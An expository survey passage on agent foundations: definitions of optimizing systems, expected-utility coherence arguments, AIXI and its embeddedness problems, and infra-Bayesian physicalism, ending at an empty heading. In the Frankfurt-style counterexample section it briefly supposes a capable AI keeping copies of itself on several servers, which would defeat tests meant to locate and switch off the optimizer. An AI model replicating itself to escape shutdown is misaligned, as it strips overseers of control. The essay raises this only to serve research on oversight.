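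The requirement that the target set be smaller than the basin is hard to state precisely. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* points out that in an infinite space the two sets can be the same size. For example, any short interval around √2 contains as many real numbers as there are positive real numbers. Measuring the sets by length fixes this case, but choosing a measure means choosing an arbitrary baseline, the same problem that the scores in bits had. Adding irrelevant variables that the system always resets to zero also inflates the basin.

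A more serious difficulty is that the target set is far larger than the set of starting states if we count exact arrangements of atoms. In a closed system, the marble can settle only by turning its energy into heat in the bowl and the air. A 5-gram marble that drops 5 centimetres releases about 2.5 millijoules, which at room temperature raises the entropy by roughly 9 × 10¹⁷ bits. The arrangements with the marble at rest therefore vastly outnumber those with the marble at the rim.

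Flint excludes the universe as a whole for this kind of reason. It tends towards a nearly uniform gas, but almost all of its possible configurations are already nearly uniform gases. Counting configurations the same way would exclude the marble, which meets the definition only if we ignore the heat and describe the system by the marble's position and velocity. So the definition applies to a system as described in chosen variables, and whether the system meets it can depend on that choice. Because every sealed system eventually runs down, Flint suggests amending the definition by supplying power from outside or by requiring convergence only up to some time T. Neither amendment specifies which variables to use.

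### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint compares optimizing systems in three respects. *Robustness* is how many kinds of perturbation a system survives, and how large they can be. *Duality* is the extent to which one can separate an engine that optimizes from an object that it works on. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target while leaving it an optimizing system. Applied to several simple systems, these give:

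| System | Perturbations it survives | Separate engine? | Change that gives it a new target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | New position or velocity | No | No microscopic change |
| Square-root program | New estimate, within limits | Yes, the code | Replace the 2 with a 3 |
| Thermostat and room | Changes in the weather | Yes, the thermostat and heater | Turn the dial |
| Tree | Lost branches, moved soil | No | Alter the DNA in every cell at once |
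| Robot moving a vase | Moved vase, new obstacles | Yes, the robot | Change a few memory cells |

These properties distinguish the searching chess player from the lookup table, whereas scoring their moves on the stored positions could not. If we treat each player and a weak opponent as one system, both systems tend towards wins from the stored positions. If someone rearranges the pieces into a position the table doesn't contain, the searching player plays as well as before, but the table starts choosing moves alphabetically. The searching player is also far easier to retarget.

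Retargetability conflicts with robustness, however, because the engine is part of the system. If a programmer can make a robot carry a ball to the top of a hill instead of the bottom by flipping one sign in its code, a memory fault can flip the same sign.

### Climbing an ordering of states

A target set only separates configurations inside it from those outside. This suits a goal like building a house better than one like gaining wealth, which has no upper limit. *Optimization*, an overview by the agent foundations group Dovetail, instead calls a system optimizing if its trajectory goes up a given ordering of its states. The group's *Order-theoretic optimization* sets out the small amount of mathematics this requires. Any two different states must be comparable, and if a ranks below b and b below c, then a must rank below c. Moments of time must also be ordered, to establish which state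 came later. Nobody has to prefer the higher states, so a ball rolling downhill counts as optimizing. This minimal definition is attractive because theorems proved from it rest on few assumptions about the real world.

An ordering of states can show that a trajectory goes up, but not that it optimizes more strongly than another. That comparison needs more information, such as the probabilities used to calculate a score in bits. "Goes up" is also ambiguous. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* notes that requiring every state to be at least as good as the one before excludes agents that accept a temporary loss for a later gain. For example, a shopkeeper who borrows to expand may be poorer after one year and richer after five. Comparing only the first and last states would include the shopkeeper, but the result would then depend on when the analyst stops watching.

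The ordering can also be chosen to fit the trajectory, since any trajectory that never repeats a state climbs the ordering that ranks states by when they occurred. *Inferring minimizers*, a draft by Alex Altair, turns to Kolmogorov complexity for an objective test of whether a system optimizes. Complexity does distinguish some cases. "Lower in the bowl is better" takes a few words, while a ranking of a gas's states by time of occurrence would have to specify where every molecule started. But complexity doesn't exclude a clock that counts seconds, which climbs a very simple ordering and keeps climbing after someone sets it back. Flint's definition excludes the clock because the clock never approaches a small target set. The order-theoretic definition has no basin or perturbations that could exclude it.

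### Which part does the optimizing?

Dovetail reserves the word "optimizer" for a region of a system that is responsible for the system's optimization. Engineers need to find that region in an AI system to inspect it or switch it off.

Altair's draft *The optimization toolbox* proposes locating the optimizer in a system by damaging one part at a time. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off by a fixed rule depending on their neighbours. A pattern called a glider gun keeps emitting gliders, small shapes that travel across the grid. The draft ranks states of the grid by how many gliders they contain. The test is to flip one cell, run the grid for 1,000 generations, count the gliders, and repeat for every other cell. The optimizer lies in the cells where a flip leaves far fewer gliders. Altair expected most flips either to stop nearly all production or to make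 no difference, but had not run the calculation.

The draft itself describes two complications. First, a change to empty cells may create a new pattern that flies into the gun and destroys it, although those cells were never part of the gun. Second, some optimization has no location. If someone sterilized a square mile of the Earth's surface, life would eventually recolonize it, so the test would not locate evolution in any particular place. The liver is again a problem, because damaging it stops a person from earning, so the test would place part of the money-making there.

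Backups cause the opposite error. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, also by Filan, adapts a thought experiment about moral responsibility to show that the test of removing or scrambling an optimizer misses some optimizers. Suppose one robot keeps a ball at the bottom of a valley while another stands by, ready to take over. Removing the working robot doesn't change where the ball ends up, so the test doesn't count that robot as an optimizer. This matters because a capable AI system might well keep copies of itself on several servers.

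*Mathematically defined optimization captures a lot of useful information* defines a score for how strongly a section of a causal network optimizes a later variable with respect to an earlier one. The score uses derivatives, so it describes small changes around one history of the world, whereas a basin of attraction also covers large ones. The analyst must still propose a section to score.

Wentworth replies that a system should count as optimizing only if it steers variables many steps away from it in a causal graph. Otherwise, one could draw a boundary around a rock, call everything that crosses it an action, and say that the rock optimizes for exactly those actions. A person planning a party acts now to affect an evening weeks away. Countless air molecules also bump against the planner's skin, but almost none of those collisions affect the party. Only a small summary of what happens at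 the planner's boundary matters that far away, and Wentworth proposes to define the planner's actions as the contents of this summary. The boundary can then move outwards from the skin to, say, a car the planner is driving, without changing the actions.

An obvious counterargument is that any utility function u over a distant outcome X gives an equivalent one over the actions themselves, u′(A) = E[u(X) | do(A)], where do(A) means that the agent takes action A. Optimizing the distant outcome therefore also optimizes something nearby. Wentworth answers that the converse fails, since a preference over one's own actions need not correspond to a preference about anything far away. This seems correct, but he accepts that distance is only a necessary condition for optimization. A bottle cap meets it, because the cap affects where the water will be next year, so a robustness condition is still needed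 to exclude the cap. Wentworth also leaves open which boundaries are natural. Markov blankets, which mark a boundary by statistical independence, are another candidate.

### Does the marble optimize?

A definition of optimization that includes a marble in a bowl may seem too broad to be useful. It would also include a metal bar whose heat evens out, if temperature is the chosen variable.

Flint replies that optimization comes in degrees. A ball in a valley stops at a barrier, but a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over. The robot makes the system robust to more perturbations but also fragile in new ways, because one wrong bit in memory can disable the robot, while few microscopic changes would stop a ball from rolling. Neither system withstands every perturbation that the other does. *The optimization toolbox* adds that sensitivities to different variables,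 such as a particle's position and its momentum, may not be comparable, and suggests averaging over a probability distribution of starting states. The system with the robot then scores higher wherever barriers are common and memory faults are rare. This result is sensible, but it means that the degree of optimization depends on which disturbances are expected.

The other reply is that optimization is a wider category than agency. On Flint's account, a tree is an optimizing system but not a goal-directed agent, a robot moving a ball is both, and a network that recognizes faces is neither. On this view, counting the marble as an optimizing system does no harm, provided nobody treats the label as evidence of danger. Kosoy objects that the definition then misses what matters about AI. Bacteria spread infection and climate warming may reinforce itself, so a theory of "optimization risks" would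 have to cover pandemics and runaway warming, which need entirely different remedies.

She herself describes agency as optimization plus learning, meaning that an agent can steer any world in a class without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Learning is essential because optimization alone would also describe a marble, which rolls downhill in valleys of every shape. The marble stops in the first hollow it reaches, whereas a robot that explored the terrain could carry it to a lower one.

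## The ideal agent: expected utility and AIXI

An agent that does not know which world it is in must choose between gambles. Kosoy's exploring robot, for example, may find a lower hollow behind the next ridge or may only waste its battery. In economics, the standard account of consistent choice between gambles is the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, an agent that maximizes expected reward and learns by a universal method. Alignment theorists often compare real agents with these two ideals.

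### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Take a finite set of outcomes. A *lottery* gives each outcome a probability. Write L ≽ M if the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M. The theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, then the agent finds some mixture of L and N exactly as good as M.
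- Independence: L ≽ M holds exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for every lottery N and every probability p above 0.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function u on outcomes such that

L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω)

The only other functions that work are au + b, with a greater than 0.

The mouse's utilities are 1 for cheese, 0.3 for a crumb and 0 for nothing. The 1 and the 0 only set the scale, while the 0.3 comes from the mouse's preferences. Continuity implies that some chance of cheese is exactly as good to the mouse as a guaranteed crumb, and that chance is the crumb's utility. Independence implies that replacing a crumb with a 0.3 chance of cheese in any larger lottery makes the lottery no better or worse to the mouse. Every lottery therefore reduces to some chance of cheese, and the mouse prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

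People do not always obey the axioms. In the Allais paradox, many prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Removing an 89% chance of a million from both options in the first choice gives the second choice, so the independence axiom requires anyone who prefers the certain million to prefer the 11% chance of one million too.

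The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay a cent for the swap. It owns A. A dealer sells it C for A and a cent, then B for C and a cent, then A for B and a cent. The agent owns A again, is three cents poorer, and would accept the same trades again. Levine suggests that competition may eliminate such agents, leaving those that a utility function describes well.

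The theorem shows only that an agent that satisfies the axioms chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility. The agent may do so without computing any utilities. Dovetail's *Ideal agent* makes this point and adds that the theorem covers a collection of independent choices, not behaviour over time. Dovetail reserves "utility maximizer" for an algorithm structured to maximize utility. The searching chess player has roughly this structure and the lookup table does not, although their moves on the stored positions reveal the same preferences.

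### Two objections to coherence arguments

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has objected that even the behavioural conclusion is empty if outcomes can be whole histories. A utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else then fits any policy in any environment. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* also calls such descriptions trivial. Under such a description, a robot that twitches at random intervals maximizes some utility function, and so does the agent in the money pump if it values histories with more trades.

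One reply is to restrict what the utility function may depend on, for example to what the agent finally owns. The three swaps then require that C with one cent less be better than A, that B with two cents less be better still, and that A with three cents less be better than that. So A with three cents less must be better than A, which no agent that likes money can accept. The restriction gives the theorem content, but it isn't part of the theorem, so an argument that advanced AI will be coherent and therefore dangerous needs it as an extra premise. Levine notes that reinforcement learning scores actions with an explicit reward, which might supply the premise, but warns that trained systems often do not adopt that reward as their utility function.

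The philosopher Elliott Thornley raises a different objection, that the theorems do not show that an agent who violates the axioms must be exploitable. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives a utility function from the axioms and does not involve anyone offering the agent trades. Separate arguments are needed to justify obeying the axioms, and the completeness axiom is especially hard to defend.

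Suppose an agent has no preference between a job in Paris and a job in Rome, and still has none after the Paris salary rises by $1,000. Its preferences are incomplete, since an agent exactly indifferent between the two jobs would prefer Paris after the raise. Such an agent might swap Paris with the raise for Rome, and then Rome for Paris without the raise, ending with a job it likes less than the one it gave up. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes how Gustafsson uses a money pump to argue for completeness, and then derives the other three axioms from completeness. It agrees with Petersen, whose rule for choosing over time protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. Under a simple rule of this kind, the agent never accepts an option worse than one it has already given up, so it would keep the job in Rome.

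No single ranking of the three jobs fits everything an agent following this rule may do. In this run, once it has Rome, it behaves as if it preferred Rome to Paris, as a defender of the theorem can point out. But if the same agent starts with Rome, it may swap it for Paris without the raise, because it has given up nothing better. A utility function over whole histories would fit both runs, but only trivially, because such a function can fit any behavior. Thornley's objection therefore seems to succeed against completeness, although it does not affect the money pump for cyclic preferences.

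### AIXI

The theorem takes the probabilities in each lottery as given, whereas AIXI has to work them out from experience. In each cycle t the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. It lives for m cycles. In cycle k it chooses

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ

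The brackets after each "max" and "Σ" hold the variable over which it ranges.

The second line contains the agent's beliefs. U is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. Each program q is a hypothesis about the world. It reads the agent's actions and outputs percepts, and must output each percept before reading the next action. Only programs that reproduce everything the agent has perceived so far count towards the sum, so AIXI learns by discarding programs that made a wrong prediction. The length of q in bits is ℓ(q), and each extra bit halves a program's weight. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) traces the selection of programs to Epicurus, who advised keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence, and their weighting to Ockham, who preferred the simplest.

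The first line describes how AIXI plans. For every possible future, AIXI adds up the rewards from now until the end of its life. It then works backwards from the last cycle, choosing the best action at each of its own turns and taking a weighted average over the possible percepts at each of the world's turns. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) compares this alternation to game-playing search, although a game-playing program assumes the opponent's best reply instead of taking an average.

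For example, suppose an agent has ten presses on a box with two buttons, and only two programs could be running the box. In the 2-bit program, each press of the left button gives a reward of 0.1, and in the 5-bit program the right button does. The programs have weights of 1/4 and 1/32, a ratio of 8 to 1. If the agent presses left first, it expects a total reward of (8 × 1 + 1 × 0.9)/9, or about 0.99, because a wrong first press loses only 0.1. If it presses right first, it expects about 0.91, so it presses left. If no reward comes, only the 5-bit program fits, and the agent presses right for the remaining nine presses.

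### Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence

Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same ingredients into a score for any agent. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they describe intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and define

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ

Here V(π, μ) is the total reward that policy π can expect in environment μ, which never exceeds 1, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. Infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight, so Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones. The weight depends on complexity, which is different from difficulty. An elaborate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores below a crude program that records which actions have led to reward, because it can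 do nothing outside chess. AIXI has the highest possible score.

The weighting rewards an agent for assuming that the world is simple, even where that assumption is wrong. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner offers a player twenty $10 notes, one at a time. The player wins each of the first twelve by saying "yes", but is shot for saying "yes" to the thirteenth. They hold that "yes" was still the intelligent answer to the thirteenth offer, given what the player knew. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their focus on performance across many environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor.

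Program lengths depend on the machine. A different universal machine could need 5 bits for the box that pays on the left and 2 bits for the one that pays on the right. If these were the only two environments, the scores would be:

| Policy | Left box 2 bits, right box 5 | Left box 5 bits, right box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always press left | 0.250 | 0.031 |
| Always press right | 0.031 | 0.250 |
| Left first, then whichever pays | 0.278 | 0.256 |
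| Right first, then whichever pays | 0.256 | 0.278 |

Swapping the lengths reverses the ranking of the first two agents. The two agents that learn outscore both of these on either machine, and the swap lowers their scores only slightly. But this depends on mistakes being reversible. If a wrong first press locked the box for good, the agent that starts with left would score 0.250 on one machine and 0.031 on the other, the same as the agent that never learns.

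### Bad universal priors

Legg and Hutter defended their choice of K by noting that changing the machine alters it by at most a constant. When a predictor uses Solomonoff's prior, the version of ξ without actions, its number of errors on a computable sequence grows at most in proportion to the sequence's complexity, so the constant adds only finitely many errors. An agent has no similar guarantee, because one bad action can permanently remove all its later opportunities.

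*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an extreme example of this, the "dogmatic prior". It starts from any computable policy π, such as doing nothing, and an environment ν that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The new mixture, ½ν + (ε/2)ξ for some small ε, is a legitimate universal prior because it still gives every computable environment some weight.

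With ε = 0.01, the agent assigns about 99% of its belief to ν. While it follows π, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so it learns nothing about whether the threat is real. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected value of deviating is at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099. If the expected value of doing nothing is even 0.02, AIXI does nothing. Its predictions of what it observes still become accurate, but it never discovers that the threat is false.

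Therefore, every computable policy scores close to the maximum on some machine's scale. Conversely, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum on another machine's scale. A second construction, for agents with a finite lifetime, scrambles the actions so that every policy is optimal. Hutter's main claim in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* had been that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to the choice of machine.

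Requiring short translations to and from some ordinary reference machine would not reliably exclude dogmatic machines. With ε = 0.01, running the ordinary machine's programs on the dogmatic one takes at most 7 extra bits by Leike and Hutter's bound, and the translation the other way is also short when the policy is as simple as doing nothing. The choice of ordinary machine would also be arbitrary. Another remedy is to make the agent explore, as BayesExp does. Its average performance approaches the best possible whichever machine is used, but it sometimes has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are likely to be disastrous.

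### Uncomputable and outside the world

No program can compute AIXI's choices, because some of the programs in the sum run forever without producing another percept, and no algorithm can always tell which. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues still treat universal AI as the theoretically well-understood endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). Hutter reports that one practical approximation learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. AIXItl, a computable variant, limits the length and running time of programs, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) constructs a prior under which AIXItl never acts.

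AIXI ignores how much computation an agent needs, which matters to every real agent. The weight 2^(−ℓ(q)) depends only on the length of the program q, so a world with a short program gets a high weight even if predicting it takes enormous computation. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) observes that AIXI's ideal policy takes no account of the agent's own computation, and so assigns no value to doing a piece of work once and reusing the result. The paper proposes an alternative that counts the work of reading observations, choosing computations and storing their results as part of what the agent does.

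AIXI's other structural failure is that it stands outside its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is computing the player. In AIXI's equation, each program receives actions from outside and cannot alter the process that selects them.

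Suppose a robot running AIXI is deciding whether to walk under falling rocks. It can represent one kind of death, because a program can stop producing percepts after a certain action. But it can't correctly represent a rock corrupting its memory so that it makes foolish choices afterwards. The equation contains a "max" for every later action, so the robot plans as though it will choose perfectly after the blow. Its closest approximation is a program in which the world stops responding to its choices once the rock lands.

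A related problem is that AIXI's hypotheses do not include any world that contains a second AIXI. The hypotheses cover only computable environments, and AIXI is uncomputable.

### Versions of AIXI inside the world

The most direct repair is to let one universal distribution predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as if the same laws produced both. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. They prove that even in a trivial environment, where each percept copies the last action, there are sequences of actions for which its predictor never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will be a copy. In the proof, an adversary picks the actions, and the sequence has to be uncomputable. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever produce such a sequence itself. They also show that the predictor can learn any deterministic environment if its predictions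 are rescaled so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to 1. The case of random environments remains open.

Other versions rely on a *reflective oracle*, an idealized device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. If a program asks the oracle what it will do and then does the opposite of the answer, the oracle avoids contradiction by answering at random. With such an oracle, an agent's hypotheses can include worlds that contain agents like itself, so its beliefs have what game theorists call a "grain of truth". Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), construct a class of strategies with this property for every computable game. Even if the players do not know the game at the start, some of these strategies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium,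 in which no player can gain much by changing strategy alone. The strategies are also limit-computable: an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, although nobody can tell when it has.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build an agent that predicts its own actions along with its percepts. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent, so its own actions are evidence about the rest of that universe. Suppose it plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, with 3 points each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 to a lone defector. Defecting scores more whatever the copy does, so standard game theory recommends it. The embedded agent expects its copy to make the same choice, so it compares 3 points for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates.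 Universes that contain similar agents have shorter descriptions, so a prior that favours simplicity makes this kind of reasoning more likely. Decision theorists have long disputed whether the reasoning is sound, because the agent's choice does not cause the copy's.

Self-prediction also helps with the falling rock. An agent that predicts its own actions can treat a universe in which those actions become foolish after a blow as an ordinary hypothesis. To use that hypothesis, the agent must plan with the future actions it predicts instead of the best possible ones. Self-AIXI, an earlier design that Meulemans and colleagues build on, does this by optimizing only the next action and using its self-model to predict the rest.

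These agents still have unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is therefore unclear how even the version with a reflective oracle would treat self-improvement. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed the most assumptions, with a model in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. In this model, a rock that overwrites some of those bits damages the agent. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence, and they leave aside more radical departures from AIXI such as infra-Bayesian physicalism.

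## Agents inside the world they reason about: infra-Bayesian physicalism

The versions of AIXI that put the agent inside its world still assume unlimited computing power. Kosoy's research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, aims at a theory of agents that are computable, can provably learn, and are part of the world they reason about. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) lists further gaps in AIXI. AIXI does well on average over possible worlds, but has no guarantee for the world it is in. Its goals concern only its own observations, and it gives no way to tell which real systems are agents or what they want.

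A guarantee about the actual world would normally be a bound on regret, but some classes of worlds don't allow one. If a wrong first press locks the two-button box for good, no agent can have low regret both in the world where the left button gives the reward and in the one where the right button does. Even when every mistake is reversible, the time needed to learn a world can grow exponentially with the length of its description. A terminal that gives a reward for the correct 20-bit password has a description only slightly longer than 20 bits, but an agent that doesn't know the password needs about half a million attempts on average to find it.

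### When no hypothesis is true

A Bayesian agent gives each of its hypotheses a probability and shifts probability towards those that predicted well. Learning theorists call a problem *realizable* if one of the hypotheses is true. Realizability is a bad assumption for a computable agent, because the agent can only consider hypotheses it has enough computing power to use, and a true hypothesis would have to describe the whole world, including the agent itself. The assumption is even harder to satisfy when the world contains other agents. If Alice and Bob try to predict each other by simulation, neither simulation finishes.

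Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 90% of the time and that it lands heads 10% of the time. After 54 heads and 46 tails, the agent favours the first hypothesis by 9⁸ to 1, or about 43 million to 1. It will therefore accept a bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $5 on tails. It expects to gain 40 cents per bet, but on average it loses $2. More tosses don't help, because the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails keeps drifting. The agent is nearly always confident in one of the two false hypotheses, so it keeps losing money.

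Adding a fair coin to the list would fix this case, but an agent smaller than its world can't list every possibility. A prior that favours simplicity gives some protection. Kosoy cites a proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that a version of Solomonoff's method learns to predict the computable, deterministic part of a sequence even when the sequence as a whole is uncomputable. But that result is about prediction, and an agent also has to act.

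### Planning for the worst case

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* for problems of this kind, as Kosoy explained on AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent does not consider any distribution in the set likelier than another. For each action, it finds the lowest expected utility under any of these distributions, then takes the action for which this minimum is highest.

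Suppose the mouse can wait under a hatch for cheese, worth 1, or eat a crumb, worth 0.3. It knows only that the chance of cheese is between 0.2 and 0.6. In the worst case, waiting has an expected value of 0.2, which is less than the crumb's 0.3, so an infra-Bayesian mouse eats the crumb. A Bayesian mouse that treated every chance in the range as equally likely would expect 0.4 from waiting, and would wait.

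The same rule can favour tossing a coin. Suppose the cheese will fall on the left with some probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and otherwise on the right. If the mouse simply picks a side, its worst-case chance of getting the cheese is 0.2. If it chooses by a fair coin toss, its chance is 0.5 whatever the probability that the cheese falls on the left. Kosoy describes the decision rule as a game against an opponent called Murphy, who picks the worst distribution in the set. This example assumes that Murphy cannot see the coin.

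*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives the definitions in terms of loss, which the agent minimizes. A *contribution* θ on a finite set X gives each element a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers add up to at most 1. A belief is a nonempty set of contributions that is closed and convex, and that includes every contribution smaller than one of its members. If Θₐ is the belief about what follows action a, and L is the loss, the agent chooses

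arg min(a) max(θ ∈ Θₐ) Σ θ(x) L(x)

Because the total can fall below 1, the agent can delete outcomes it has ruled out without rescaling the rest, and so keep track of how well each contribution predicted what happened.

Using sets lets a hypothesis be true without being complete. "Each toss lands heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6" is true of both the fair coin and a coin whose bias drifts within that range by some uncomputable rule. Under this hypothesis the $5 bet has a worst case of −$2.60, so the agent declines it. If one of the agent's hypotheses is true in this looser sense, a corresponding bound on *infra-Bayesian regret* guarantees that the agent eventually does about as well as the best worst case that the hypothesis allows.

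This pessimism needs a justification. If the set contains every distribution, all policies may have the same worst case, which leaves no basis for choosing between them. Even a narrower set can make an agent give up a large likely gain to avoid a small loss. Kosoy has conjectured that the worst-case rule is the only one that satisfies a short list of axioms, and says that a proof would do much to answer doubts about the rule.

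### Which programs a universe runs

Infra-Bayesianism by itself still describes the world through the agent's actions and observations. Physics is simple when described in terms of particles or fields, but not in terms of the pixels of one robot's camera. To predict the pixels, a hypothesis needs *bridge rules* that locate the robot in the universe and translate physical states into its observations.

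Bridge rules distort the agent's measure of simplicity. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, late 2021) gives the example of throwing a towel over the camera. "If every pixel goes black, the laws of physics change" is a short addition to a hypothesis about pixels. If the addition takes 10 bits, the agent gives the resulting hypothesis about a thousandth of the weight of ordinary physics, and no observation counts against it until the pixels do go black. Stating the same exception in physical terms would require a very long description of the camera and the towel.

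Infra-Bayesian physicalism describes the universe from outside and treats the agent as one of the programs the universe may run. A hypothesis consists of a set Φ of possible physical states of the universe, where a state can be an entire history, and an infra-Bayesian belief Ξ about pairs (γ, φ). Here φ is a physical state and γ is a list of the results of all the programs under consideration. Γ is the set of all such lists, including those with incorrect arithmetic. The agent needs the incorrect lists because it has not computed everything and may not know which list is right.

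The *bridge transform* turns this belief into one about which programs the universe runs. It adds a set α of lists, which stands for what the physical state reveals about computation. If all the lists in α agree on a program's result, the universe runs that program. If α leaves the result entirely open, the universe doesn't run it. A contribution ω over triples (γ, α, φ) belongs to the transform Br(Ξ) exactly when it meets two conditions:

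- It gives weight only to triples in which γ belongs to α.
- For every function s from Γ to Γ, replacing each γ by s(γ), deleting the triples in which s(γ) is not in α, and then dropping α gives a member of Ξ.

In other words, α may leave a result open only if changing that result would still be compatible with the physical state.

Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1 and a lamp shows the output, so the hypothesis permits only the pairs (0, off) and (1, on). If the lamp is on, α cannot contain both outputs, because changing 1 to 0 would give the excluded pair (0, on). So α contains only 1, and the universe runs the program. If the lamp is instead on whatever the output, changing 1 to 0 gives a permitted pair, so α may contain both outputs, and the program need not be running.

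The test also works when the evidence is noisy. If the lamp is on with probability 0.9 when the program outputs 1 and 0.2 when the program outputs 0, the two distributions overlap by 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that the universe does not run the program is then at most 0.3.

Physicalism needs infra-Bayesian beliefs because the test depends on what would follow if a program had a different output. An ordinary Bayesian who is certain that the output is 1 assigns zero probability to the pair (0, on), even when the lamp is always on. The transform would then imply that the universe runs this program and every other program whose output the Bayesian knows.

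A physicalist agent's loss depends on what programs output (γ) and which programs the universe runs (α). A selfish agent can care about which inputs the universe runs its code on, since those inputs are its experiences. An agent that wants diamonds can care about the computations that define diamonds, whether or not it ever sees one. All such agents have loss functions over the same domain, so two of them can want the same thing. AIXI's rewards, by contrast, depend on its own observations, which another agent does not share.

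### Scoring a goal in bits

There is no obvious physicalist counterpart of AIXI, an ideal agent with the highest possible score. Kosoy and Appel instead define how intelligent a given program is relative to a given goal. Let G be the program, G* the policy it carries out, and ξ a baseline distribution over policies. Written with a utility function U instead of their loss function, the measure is

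g(G | U) = −log₂ Pr(π ~ ξ) [ U(G, π) ≥ U(G, G*) ]

where U(G, π) is the expected utility if the code of G had produced policy π. This is close to Yudkowsky's suggestion of counting how few plans are at least as good as the one chosen. If one random policy in 2²⁰, or about a million, does at least as well as G, the score is 20 bits.

To infer a program's goal, Kosoy subtracts the complexity of the utility function from the score, giving g(G | U) − K(U). If the score is 20 bits and the utility function takes 5 bits to describe, the difference is 15 bits, and the goal explains the program's behavior well. If the function takes 25 bits, the difference is −5, and the goal takes more bits to describe than it accounts for. When both functions fit the same program equally well, the 5-bit function is 2²⁰ times as probable as the 25-bit one.

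This penalty roughly cancels the score of the trivial utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does, provided that the baseline favours simple policies. If the shortest program for the agent's policy has n bits, a policy drawn at random from the baseline matches it with probability roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so the trivial function scores about n bits. But describing the function requires describing the policy, which also takes about n bits, so the score minus the penalty is close to zero.

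The baseline needs to favour simple policies. Under a uniform baseline, a program that pushes left a thousand times would score 1,000 bits for the very simple goal of pushing left, because it matches only one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of pushes. Favouring simplicity makes this policy common under the baseline, so it scores only a few bits. A thermostat's one-line policy scores low for the same reason.

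Kosoy's later version, the algorithmic descriptive agency measure, scores a policy using the combination of goal and prior beliefs that best explains it. She interprets the score as roughly the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. The score therefore can't exceed the policy's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest program, by more than a constant. This is awkward because a short program that searches for a very long time has the same low limit as a short program that does hardly anything. Kosoy expects to replace Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that takes computing time into account. The score also depends on the policy and not on how a program computes it, so it would not distinguish the searching chess player from the lookup table in games that stay within the stored positions.

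### Finding the user

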